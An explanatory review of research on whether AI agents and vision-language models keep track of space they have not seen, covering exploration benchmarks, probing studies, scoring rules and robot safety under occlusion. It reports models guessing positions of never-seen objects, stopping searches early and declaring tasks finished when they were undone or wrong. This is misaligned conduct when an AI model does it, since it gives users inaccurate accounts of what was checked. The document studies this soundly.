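Terra gave a position slightly more often for objects it had never seen than for objects it had seen but whose images it had lost. The owner of the flat would want to know which had happened, because the agent should search somewhere new if it never saw the keys, but go back to where it has been if it saw them and lost the image.

Haiku had the opposite problem. It failed to see about a third of the objects, compared with 8% for Terra, but still gave positions for 95 of its 320 unseen objects. These positions were mostly guesses, with a median error of 2.4 metres. Only 32% were in the correct quarter of the floor plan as seen from the start, compared with 25% expected by chance.

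### Did they look in the right places?

A model can only report its gaps honestly if it keeps track of them, but it could also leave fewer gaps. To measure how well models explore, the researchers had each model answer the questions but changed how the route was chosen. In one comparison, a program took 40 random steps and gave the model every photograph along the way. In another, the model got the photographs along the ideal route, the shortest one that reveals the evidence for every answerable question. A third repeated the random walk but gave the model only the start image and the last eight photographs, the same limit that applies when it explores for itself.

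| | Own exploration | Random walk, all photographs | Random walk, recent photographs | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7% | 61.8% | 43.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2% | 59.2% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1% | 61.4% | 37.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 54.0% | 46.5% | 67.5% |

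Terra beats the random walk by 17 points when both have the same memory, although it appears to explore worse than chance in the second column. The total score combines exploration, forgetting and willingness to guess, so it is a poor measure of any one of them.

A more direct measure is how often a model saw all the evidence in an episode, compared with a random walk of the same length. Every proprietary model except GPT-6 Luna beat the random walk, by up to 33.5 percentage points. Of the 17 open and specialized models, 12 did worse than the random walk because they went back and forth between a few photographs or turned in place.

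The two families of proprietary models stopped at very different times. The Claude models answered after a median of 11 to 17 steps and never used all 40. Continuing helps even a random walk, which had shown all the evidence in 36.7% of episodes after 20 steps and in 56.2% after 40. The GPT models mostly used all their steps, but about a third of Sol's and Terra's moves led back to photographs they had already seen. Luna visited only 16 different viewpoints in 38 steps.

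Taking more steps does not show that a model knows how much it has left to see. In another experiment with E3VS-Bench, Sakamoto and colleagues started models at a view that already contained the answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash still took an average of 6.6 more steps before stopping, and Qwen3-VL-8B took 12.1.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESI-Bench*, found that models made the opposite error and stopped exploring too soon. Their benchmark has 3,081 tasks in simulated buildings, where the agent can move, pick things up and pour them out. It has 30 steps and must give its confidence along with its answer. The prompt included the instruction "Do not answer until you have enough evidence", but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 often answered after a few steps, with high confidence even when the view was ambiguous. In one case, a model mistook a piano for a cupboard, moved backwards and to the left, and became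 more confident in the wrong answer without looking from an angle that could have corrected it.

Some tasks are about what is inside a container, such as whether there is a chestnut in a glass. GPT-5 got 45.0% of these right from the first image and 42.5% after exploring. When given the views from a reference route, it got 95.0%, so it could recognize the evidence but didn't collect it when exploring. People who explored for themselves got 92.5%.

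Hong and colleagues also compared the routes of people and models:

| Share of searches in which the agent | People | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| looked from clearly different viewpoints | 71.8% | 43.5% | 39.2% |
| got a view that could decide between rival answers | 62.7% | 31.5% | 28.7% |
| changed its answer after seeing more | 41.3% | 18.9% | 16.4% |

They conclude that models stick to their first impression. But a model that never gets a view that contradicts its first answer has little reason to change it. Dividing the last row by the one above gives 0.66 for people, 0.60 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.57 for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because some changes of answer may have come in searches without such a view. It still suggests that people and these models differed mainly in whether they looked for evidence that could prove them wrong.

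## Do models stop searching while places remain unchecked?

They often do. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had leading models of autumn 2026 control a robot in simulated kitchens. In about a quarter of the failures they analysed, the robot never opened the drawer, cabinet, box or cover that hid an object it needed. The cameras had usually shown the hiding place at least five times. It is less clear whether the models had lost track of the unopened places or knew about them and stopped anyway.

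Most of the tests described so far end with the model answering a question. When the task is to find or do something, a model that fails to keep track of what it hasn't seen may stop too soon without saying anything false.

### Closed cupboards in a simulated kitchen

RoboQuest has ten tasks for a robot arm on a wheeled base. In Search Room, the robot has to find two or three objects, which could be anywhere in a kitchen with four, six or eight compartments, and collect them on a tray. In other tasks, it has to find information on the underside of a mug or the far side of a cube, or run an experiment, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one out. Before each decision, the model gets three camera images and a count of how many of its 200 decisions remain. It can move the arm, drive, wait or give up. To finish, the robot must press a button, which freezes the score, so the model has to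 judge when it has seen enough.

Six models each attempted 50 versions of every task. Their 500 episodes ended as follows:

| | Finished correctly | Pressed the button with the task undone or wrong | Gave up | Ran out of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8% | 30.2% | 13.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.2% | 61.8% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.8% | 31.6% | 53.4% | 1.2% |
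| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.2% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 21.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 53.6% | 34.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.0% | 55.6% | 0.8% | 41.6% |

The six models together solved Search Room in only 4 of 300 attempts. The limit of 200 decisions was enough to complete the task. When a scripted robot's routes were converted into the same commands, a typical search took 66 decisions and none took more than 200.

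Liu and colleagues then analysed the failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each thing left undone, a program found the first mistake in the recording that the robot didn't correct. In the largest group, 38% to 41% of failures, the model stopped or made a decision before the cameras had shown the evidence it needed. Another 25% to 34% were wrong decisions despite sufficient evidence, 19% to 23% were failed movements, and the rest were accidental damage, such as spilled balls. A person who checked 50 of the program's labels against the videos agreed with 46.

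In 43% to 51% of failures, the robot never put a needed object where it belonged. In about half of these cases, or 23% to 25% of all failures, the object was in a container the robot had never opened. In only 1% to 3% of all failures, the object was in a hiding place the cameras had never shown. In another 15% to 22%, the robot had the object, or a token that would unlock it, in view and left it there.

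Models left some containers unopened because they ran out of decisions, not because they stopped too soon. GPT-6.1 Sol often ran out, and the published shares imply that the episodes in which it did account for about two-fifths of its unopened containers. The same calculation gives about a sixth for GPT-6 Astra and almost none for Opus.

### Seeing a cupboard is not seeing inside it

An occupancy map doesn't mark the inside of a closed cupboard as unknown, just as it didn't for the sideboard in the flat. Much like the map, the models repeatedly had the container in view but did not treat its inside as a place still to be searched, even though, according to the Search Room instructions, the objects could be anywhere in the kitchen and compartments with handles could be opened.

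The cube task may show the same error on a smaller scale. The robot sorts cubes by their painted faces, some of which point away from the cameras. The models put 22% to 37% of the cubes that satisfied the rule in the wrong bin, but only 5% to 10% of the others. Counting unseen faces as blank would produce this pattern, because a cube whose only painted face is out of sight would seem to have none. Turning a cube isn't hard for these models, since all three succeeded every time when asked to do only that.

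Liu and colleagues also varied how much was hidden at the start of four tasks. When every object was in view, the models missed an average of 0.62 requirements per episode because they lacked evidence. When at least one object was covered, that average rose to 0.94. Other kinds of failure barely changed, so hiding an object made the models less likely to find it without making them worse at handling it.

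A program can keep closed containers on the list of places to search. *Knowing Where to Look* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that does this in a real office. The robot divides the space into small cells and stores the probability that each one contains the object it is looking for. A vision-language model guesses where such objects usually are, and the robot updates these guesses with what its sensors detect. In a scheme like this, seeing a closed drawer provides no evidence about what is inside, so the inside keeps its probability until the robot opens the drawer.

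### When is "not found" justified?

A search can also end with a report that the object isn't there. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such reports in a simulator built from scans of real buildings. The researchers started with instructions that send an agent to an object in a particular room, then had a language model replace the object with one that the room doesn't contain. For example, an instruction to turn off the exhaust fan in the laundry room became an instruction to sit on the stool there. Each false instruction is paired with a true one, so the object is in the room half of the time. The agent has to reach the room, search it, and declare the object found or not found.

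How far "not found" is justified depends on how much the agent has seen. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the object is in the room, and let c be the share of its possible places that the agent has checked, weighted by how likely each place is. If the agent would recognize the object on sight, then after a search that finds nothing

P(absent) = (1 − q) / (1 − qc)

If the object has a 50% chance of being in the room (q = 0.5), an agent that says "not found" before entering has a 50% chance of being right. If it has checked 80% of the places without finding the object, the chance is 83%. To be 95% sure, it has to check about 95% of them.

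Su and colleagues include coverage in their main score, REV-SPL, which stands for "reach, explore, verify" and extends an older measure of path efficiency. In a slightly simplified but equivalent form, it is the average over all episodes of

R × D × C × min(p, ℓ) / max(p, ℓ)

R is 1 if the agent reached the right room, and D is 1 if its decision was right; otherwise each is 0. C is the share of the room's labelled objects that the agent saw, p is the length of its search inside the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. An agent that correctly reports "not found" after seeing 80% of the objects on a search half as long as the reference scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With the same coverage, it would also score 0.4 for a search twice as long as the reference.

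The scores are very low. The best system, the researchers' own ROAM, scored 6.1%. It uses a trained navigator to find the room and GPT-3.5 to direct the search inside it. DUET, an older navigation model with an added "not found" option, scored 4.2%, and a system in which Gemini 2.0 Flash chose each move scored 1.5%. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

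ROAM reached the right room in 58.6% of episodes, and in 37.6% it also made the right decision. Its decisions were therefore right about 64% of the time once it was in the room, not far above the roughly 50% for an agent that always reports "not found". Its correct episodes received about a sixth of the possible REV-SPL credit on average. Coverage was 82%, so most of the loss came from searches much shorter or longer than the reference. REV-SPL therefore depends heavily on search length, and an agent that saw the whole room from the doorway and correctly reported "not found" without taking a step would score zero.

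When ROAM wrongly reported that an existing object was missing, the cause in 55.7% of cases was that it had never reached the object's room and had seen none of it.

Full coverage on this benchmark doesn't include the insides of containers, because C counts labelled objects in view and the check that an object is absent uses only photographs of the room. An agent could see every labelled object in a kitchen and be marked correct for answering "not found" when asked for a plate, all without opening a cupboard. In a real home, the agent should also say that it didn't open the cupboards.

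### Giving up inside a single picture

Models also stop too soon when searching a single image. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models large, crowded pictures and asked about small details, such as the colour of the shoes worn by somebody with a white shoulder bag. The model sees the whole picture, but in too little detail to answer, and can zoom in on one region at a time.

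The researchers used GPT-6.1 to sort the failures of two small open models. In some failures, the model stopped searching and answered that the target was absent or that it couldn't determine the answer. In others, it gave an unhedged wrong answer after a single zoom. Together these made up 75.1% of failures for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.4% for Gemma4-E4B. A person checked a sample of 50 labels and agreed with 96% of them. The figures may overstate the problem of stopping early, since some of these searches would have failed however long they continued.

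The training method, called Persistent Exploration, gives an idea of how many could have succeeded. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward:

1. The model searches and answers as usual.
2. If the answer is wrong, a program deletes it along with the reasoning behind it, but keeps the record of earlier zooms.
3. The program inserts a sentence saying that the evidence isn't decisive yet and that a different region needs inspecting. It then forces another zoom.
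4. This repeats until the answer is right or the model reaches a limit.
5. Training rewards the searches that succeed, penalizes the premature answers, and teaches the model to judge whether it should accept an answer or try again.

During training, these forced retries turned 18% to 29% of initial failures into successes. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 66.0% of the hardest test questions correctly, compared with 50.0% after standard reinforcement learning and 42.5% before either kind of training. Gemma4-E4B reached 40.6%, compared with 27.4% with the standard method. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 59.4% with another method that gives hard problems extra attempts but starts each attempt from scratch, so the record of failed zooms seems to have helped.

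Training reduced the share of searches that the model stopped prematurely from 29.2% to 9.7%. But it increased the share in which the model went back to the same region for no good reason from 5.1% to 63.2%.

### Stops that the model itself doubted

In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 follow written directions through simulated buildings. They report that the model sometimes stopped early and described what it had not checked. In the run they examined, it failed on 18 of 100 routes, and all 18 attempts ended when the model chose to stop. In seven of them, it stopped within the first 100 of its 500 allowed movements.

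The model claimed success in only one of the 18 closing messages. In two, it wrote that it hadn't reached the goal. In the other 15, which the researchers call gambles, it wrote that it could not confirm its arrival. Opus stopped after 77 movements in one of these episodes and wrote, "I never actually saw a bathroom". The correct way had been in view in 14 of the 18 episodes, but the model turned back in only three.

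The evidence has two weaknesses. A separate copy of Opus 5.5 did the analysis, and no person checked it. The researchers also describe the closing messages only for failures. If Opus expresses the same doubts after most of its successes, we can learn little from the messages about whether it had noticed a particular gap. The study also includes 31 trials with a real four-legged robot, but the gambles all come from the simulator.

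### What else could make a model stop?

If the closing messages are taken at face value, Opus had a record of what was missing and stopped anyway. It did something similar in ActSpace-Bench when it answered questions about objects that it noted it had never seen. Stopping early is therefore not proof that a model is unaware of a gap. Researchers could separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time in a test like RoboQuest:

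| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| No record of the unopened containers | Ask at the moment of stopping which ones are still closed | The model can't name them |
| Lost images | Keep every image in the context | It opens more containers |
| Costly steps | Raise the limit, or hide the count of remaining decisions | It searches for longer |
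| A habit of stopping | Make it continue, without a hint about where to look | It goes straight to the unopened containers |
| Weak planning | Show it a list of the unopened containers | It still doesn't open them |

No one seems to have run this set of tests, but there is some evidence on each cause.

Stopping with places unchecked can be justified when checking them would take too much travel. *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) uses simulated homes in which the robot knows where every container is but not what is inside, and scores planners by how far the robot travels. If only travel matters and a distant cupboard is very unlikely to hold the object, it is sensible to leave the cupboard shut, though the agent can still report that it did not look inside.

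RoboQuest doesn't deduct points for extra steps, but its limit of 200 decisions may partly explain why models stop searching. When Opus gave up, it typically had 24 decisions left, and it needed an average of 26 to open a drawer or cabinet. Another attempt would probably have failed by then, and Opus's mistake was in how it had used the first 176. The limit explains less about GPT-6 Astra, which needed about 10 decisions per opening and used an average of 144 per episode. Difficulty with handles doesn't explain much either. The three models opened 75% to 90% of the compartments they tried, though they may have tried the easier ones.

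Lost images could matter more, because the models in RoboQuest kept their whole written history but only the two latest sets of images. A cupboard that had been in view five times might therefore be in none of the images when the model decided to finish. Unless the model had mentioned the cupboard in its notes, it would have no record of it.

Su and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate search routes may also teach it to say "not found" too early, because it never gets an explicit signal that a search is complete. But stopping early doesn't fully explain the failures in single pictures. When Sarch and colleagues made the model with standard training use all its turns, its overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.7% to 62.3%, and it gained less than three points on the hardest questions. If the model had known where it still needed to look and had only stopped too early,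 the extra turns should have helped more.

Weak planning can cause failure even when nothing is hidden. In the simple two-dimensional worlds of *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), models solved none of the 105 episodes with a switch and a gate. In 38 of them, the agent stood on the switch that would have opened the gate and didn't use it. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sorted 30 failures of GPT-5-mini in a text-based household simulator by what the model had been told before it went wrong. In 8 of them the model lacked information it needed, and in 20 it had the information but acted against it. RoboQuest's models failed in this second way when they saw objects on the counter and left them there, and a better record of unseen places would not have prevented those failures.

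The simplest way to test whether models know about the unopened containers is still to ask them. RoboQuest labels failures by what the robot saw and touched, not by what the models wrote. If a model's written reasoning just before the button press mentions a cupboard that is still closed, the model stopped despite having a record that the cupboard was unchecked. Otherwise, it may have had no such record, or may have had one it didn't write down.

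## Is the gap known inside the model but left unsaid?

Nobody seems to have found out whether models internally represent which space they haven't seen. Some language models have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. Some vision-language models have the right answer available partway through their computation but then give a wrong one. But no published study seems to have read from such a model's activations which parts of a building it has and hasn't observed.

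### Four possible causes

Suppose the agent in the flat tells the owner that it found no keys but doesn't mention that it hasn't seen the bedroom. It may never have recorded the gap, because it didn't combine its separate views to work out that none of them shows the bedroom. It may have recorded the gap and then lost the record. It may still have the record but be unable to express it in the form requested, such as points on a plan. Or it may be able to name the bedroom as unseen but leave it out because training and scoring have rewarded it for just giving an answer.

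The models' behaviour gives some hints about the cause. Opus knew it was guessing in ActSpace-Bench, which fits the last cause. Terra's refusals to answer about objects whose images had dropped out fit a lost record. Scores fell slightly when Zhang and colleagues had models write a map first, which suggests trouble with the format.

The digit experiments by Toh and colleagues suggest that a model can also fail to form a record of where it has looked. With every earlier glimpse still in its context, Gemini 3.1 Pro made an average of 3.5 moves and uncovered 57.7% of a digit's strokes. When a grid map replaced the old glimpses, it made 6.2 moves and uncovered 71.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 71.0% to 81.3%. The map can't have held more evidence than the glimpses did, so the models apparently had the evidence but had not organized it into such a record. It is also possible that the map's blank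 cells simply encouraged them to keep looking.

### What a linear probe can show

To look for a record inside a model, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact from the model's activations. For the flat, they would record the activations h from many different walks and label each walk 1 if the agent had seen the right side of the kitchen and 0 if it hadn't. They would then fit weights w and a constant c so that

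p = σ(w · h + c)

comes close to the label. Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe does much better than chance on new walks, the activations contain the fact in a simple form.

A probe must be tested on examples that are different enough from the ones it was trained on. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which probes a vision-language model on images of construction hazards, uses 355 pairs of matched images and never splits a pair between training and testing, so the probe can't succeed by recognizing a scene from training.

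A model might not use the information that a probe finds in it. To test whether it does, researchers have to erase the signal, strengthen it or replace it with one from another input, and see whether the output changes. The information might also be present when a probe fails, since a weighted sum can't extract it from every form in which a network might store it.

A more powerful probe could detect information encoded in more forms, but it might also compute the answer itself. This is a particular problem for unseen space, because the model's context often contains the agent's whole history. A powerful probe with access to all the activations could compute what the agent had seen even if the model had never done so. A better test is whether a simple probe can detect this information at the moment when the model chooses what to say or do.

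### A map in a blind agent's memory

The closest evidence about space comes from much simpler agents. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents that could sense only their own movement in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023). Each agent was given the direction and distance from its starting point to a goal, which it then had to reach. Its memory was a list of numbers that the network updated at every step, with nothing map-like built in. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time.

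The researchers then trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of its path. The overlap between the drawn and true plans (their shared area divided by their combined area) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. A second agent that started with the first one's memory also scored 13 points higher on path efficiency than one that started with an empty memory.

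But the plan had only two values, free and not free, with none for "unknown". When an agent had followed one wall, the plan often included a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, although the agent had never touched that wall. So the plan mixed what the agent had found with what houses are usually like.

A second network used the agent's memory to mark the places where the agent had been, which is probably the closest anyone has come to reading "seen" and "unseen" from a memory. The network was less confident about detours, and further tests suggested that the agent had forgotten them. This makes sense for an agent that only has to reach a goal, since dead ends don't help it get there, but an agent searching for keys needs to remember which dead ends it has already checked.

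Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sighted agents find easier ways to solve the task. If so, a vision-language model could also navigate well without an internal map.

People also mix what they saw with what they inferred. In *Wide-Angle Memories of Close-Up Scenes*, Intraub and Richardson (1989) had viewers draw photographs from memory, and the drawings usually included surroundings from beyond the picture's edge, an effect psychologists call boundary extension. Bainbridge and Baker (2020) tested a much larger and more varied set of photographs and found that viewers left out the edges about as often as they added to them. Viewers tended to add surroundings to close-ups of objects and leave them out of wide views.

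### Signals of not knowing

The evidence is stronger for text. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three language models questions along with text to answer them from. In one dataset, MuSiQue, the unanswerable questions needed several facts and the text lacked at least one of them, which is a little like having seen only part of one's surroundings.

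A model called Flan-UL2 almost never declined these questions, with an F1 of 6.8%. A linear probe of its last layer, taken at the first token of the reply, scored 78.3%. Marking every question as unanswerable would have scored 57%, so the probe was reading something real. (The evidence from another dataset, Natural Questions, is weaker. There, the probes scored 85.5% to 87.3%, but marking everything would have scored 82%.)

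When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, Flan-UL2's own score on MuSiQue rose from 6.8% to 67.3%, while the probe's score stayed at 78.3%. The hint affected the model's answers much more than what a probe could read. Across models and datasets, it also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

The signal also influenced the replies. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased it during a test on a third dataset, Flan-UL2's F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1% to 31.2%.

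Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a related signal for unfamiliar names in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate components, ideally with one meaning each. One component was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as Michael Jordan, and another for names it couldn't, such as "Michael Joordan". When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name component in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the familiar-name component, it invented facts about a made-up player.

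These components were already present in Gemma 2 before chat training, and they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Training a model to decline questions may therefore work partly by connecting refusals to a signal that already exists. If a model has no signal for unseen space, training it to decline questions about that space can't work this way.

Neither signal would be enough in the flat. "Bedroom" is a familiar word, so a detector of unfamiliar names would not flag a bedroom the agent has never entered. The unanswerability signal depends on a question, so it can't list unchecked places before anyone asks one. These models are also old and read only text.

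### Available but unused, or missing?

Newer work on images has found both kinds of failure. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, edited pictures to make a familiar count wrong, for example by giving an ostrich three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. The researchers trained small networks to read the count from each layer. In 49.8% of cases where the model answered with the familiar number, a network reading a middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the 7B version.

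They then ran the model on an edited picture, copied the activations at the prompt's last token, and put them into the model's run on the normal picture. This hardly affected the answer when done in the early and middle layers, but from about three-quarters of the way through the network, it moved the model's preference towards the count in the edited picture. They conclude that the model can represent visual evidence without using it to decide the answer. However, the swap replaced only one token's activations, and later layers could still get information about the original picture from the other tokens, so the middle layers may matter more than this test suggests.

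Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, using views in which perspective could make the smaller of two objects look larger. Probes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B could easily read which object looked larger, but did little better than chance on which was actually larger. The model seems to lack this information, although with only 270 misleading views, a linear probe could have missed it. Missing information would also explain why fine-tuning mostly taught the model to decline these questions rather than answer them correctly. The researchers didn't probe the hidden-object cases, in which models often could tell that the target was out of sight but answered anyway.

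In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear probes could identify answers that didn't depend on the image. The probes did so 72.2% of the time in one open model and 61.2% in another, where chance is 50%. Probes that used the difference between two matched answers reached 91.8% and 77.4%, but a robot normally has only one answer to use. Some labels may also be wrong, because an answer counted as independent of the image if the model gave much the same one without it. A model could use the image and still give the answer it would have given without it. The researchers didn't test whether changing the signal the probes detected would change the answer.

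### An experiment that would settle it

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) already contains much of the design. It uses a grid world in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B can see everything. A probe receives the model's activations and the coordinates of a cell, and predicts what is there, such as a wall or the goal. For unseen space, the researchers would hide most of the grid and have the probe predict whether the model has observed the cell:

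1. An open model follows scripted routes through text-only buildings, and a program records which cells it has observed. Text removes the problem of misread images.
2. The routes come in pairs with the same length, final position and last view, but only one of the two includes a look at a particular corner. The probe then can't guess the answer from how far the agent has walked. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) takes a similar precaution with robots, changing the instruction from ketchup to milk while the scene stays the same.
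3. The researchers train a separate linear probe for each cell and test it on new buildings. One linear probe that also received the coordinates would not work, because it could only add a fixed amount for each position, whatever the model had seen.
4. They ask the model to mark the unseen cells, and separately let it report on its search without mentioning gaps.
5. They erase the signal, or swap it between the two routes in a pair, and check whether the model's marks, report and next move change.

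The results would help to separate the four causes:

| Can the probe tell whether the model has seen a cell? | Does the model mark unseen cells when asked? | Does it mention them unprompted? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No | No record |
| At first, but not later | No | No | Lost record |
| Yes | No | No | Trouble expressing it as a map |
| Yes | Yes | No | Habit of answering |

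Outside researchers can't run this on GPT-6.1 Terra or Claude Opus 5.5 because they don't have access to the activations, but the developers could.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models guess when they don't know the answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model should always guess to get the best score. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will favour models that guess.

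They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

This would discourage wild guesses, but it wouldn't necessarily make a model reveal that it hasn't looked. The model outside the bathroom is 95% sure that the floor is dry. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering "dry" earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, and the model should still answer without going in. With a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points and the average falls to −4, so the model should decline. A test would have to give separate credit for saying that the floor is unseen.

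The scoring argument fits the effect of the hint on Flan-UL2 and the finding that models of late 2026 declined far more often when the instructions offered that option. But the leading developers all face much the same public tests, and GPT-6.1 Terra still declined far more often in ActSpace-Bench than Claude Opus 5.5, so developers' own training choices must matter too. Developers could have reasons to reward guessing even if the tests changed, since users may prefer a confident answer to "I don't know".

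Models may also guess because they have had little practice at answering any other way. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026) notes that training data for reasoning about unobserved content remains limited. The best answer about a partly seen room is often a bound, such as "at least three chairs", rather than a definite number or a refusal. A model that has rarely seen such answers in training may not give them even when a test would reward them.

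## Why does it matter for acting safely in a new place?

An agent that loses track of what it hasn't seen can cause harm by treating unseen space as empty and moving into it too fast. It can also report that a place is safe after checking only part of it, or take a step it can't undo, such as turning on a stove, before it has looked. Roboticists have studied unsafe movement for decades, and a recent benchmark measures how many hazards vision-language models miss when they inspect a room. The case for looking before an irreversible step is still supported mostly by argument.

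### How fast can a robot approach space it hasn't seen?

To be sure of stopping within a distance d, a robot must keep its speed v low enough that

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here t is the delay between seeing an obstacle and starting to brake, and a is the braking deceleration. The robot travels v·t during the delay and another v²/(2a) while braking.

Suppose a robot takes 0.5 seconds to start braking, slows at 2 m/s² and can see 3 metres of clear floor ahead. Its top safe speed is about 2.6 m/s. If its software also counts the next 6 metres of unseen floor as clear, the calculated top speed rises to about 5.1 m/s, and the robot needs all 9 metres to stop. If there is a box just beyond the floor it can see, the robot covers 2.5 of the 3 metres before it starts to brake and hits the box at about 4.9 m/s.

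The problem is much smaller for slow robots. At 1 m/s, this robot stops within 0.75 metres. But the rule also requires the floor in view to stay clear. If someone could step out from behind a cupboard 1 metre ahead, d is 1 metre and the top safe speed is about 1.2 m/s, however much clear floor the robot can see.

*Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (Mahesh, Poyrazoglu and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with a simulated ground robot in winding spaces, where each bend hid what came next. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without a collision. When the robot had only a map of what it could see, raising its top speed from 2 to 3 m/s cut the average success rate from 88% to 66%. In the most winding spaces, the rate fell from 80% to 42%. The researchers then gave the robot a correct map of the area just out of view and a point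 there to aim for. With this information, the average was 94% at 2 m/s and 93% at 3 m/s, so the extra speed was dangerous mainly because the robot couldn't see round the bends.

### Treating unknown space as free or as blocked

Many motion planners, the programs that choose a robot's path, work from an occupancy map. The designer decides whether the planner treats the map's unknown cells as free, which is optimistic, or as blocked, which is cautious.

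*FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an optimistic and a cautious planner, each flying a drone through ten simulated forests 50 metres square. Each planner reached the goal in nine of the ten. On successful flights, the optimistic planner flew an average of 105 metres and the cautious one 156 metres, 48% further. The cautious planner's longest flight was 268 metres, more than twice the optimistic planner's longest.

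Optimism didn't lower the success rate in the forests, but it did in another simulation, where an obstacle stood just behind a corner. Here the drone committed to its whole planned path, including the part through unseen space. It completed all five flights when its top speed was 4 m/s, two of five at 6 m/s and none at 8 m/s. In the crashes, it detected the obstacle too late to plan a new path.

FASTER, the researchers' own planner, avoids this by planning two paths at a time:

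1. One path leads towards the goal and may pass through unknown space.
2. A backup path branches off before the unknown space begins. It stays within space that the sensors have shown to be free, and ends in a stop.
3. The drone follows the path to the goal only as far as the branching point. If the program hasn't found a new pair of paths by then, the drone takes the backup path and stops.

The program uses the braking part of the stopping rule to choose the branching point, which is the last point at which the drone could still stop before entering unknown space. With the backup path, the drone completed all 15 flights around the corner with the hidden obstacle. In a separate corner test, it reached 6.02 m/s, compared with 5.06 m/s for a planner that used only known free space. So a robot can plan a route through unseen space without relying on that space being empty to stay safe.

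The safety proof for FASTER assumes that the map has no errors and that nothing around the robot moves. *DYNUS* (2025) points out that a moving obstacle can suddenly occupy space that was free when the robot saw it. *SANDO* (2026) lists FASTER among several planners that assume free space stays free. The same problem arises when someone leaves keys on the table after the agent has checked the living room, but a robot that wrongly assumes space is still free could hit a person.

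### A child behind a queue of cars

There seems to be no official record of a robot injuring someone because a vision-language model ignored space it hadn't seen. The closest documented case involves a driverless car and a child who stepped out from between two vehicles.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary record *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. A car operated by Waymo was driving without passengers at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15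 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. When the NTSB published the record in March, it had not determined the cause.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison is about reaction speed, so it doesn't settle whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children in the area.

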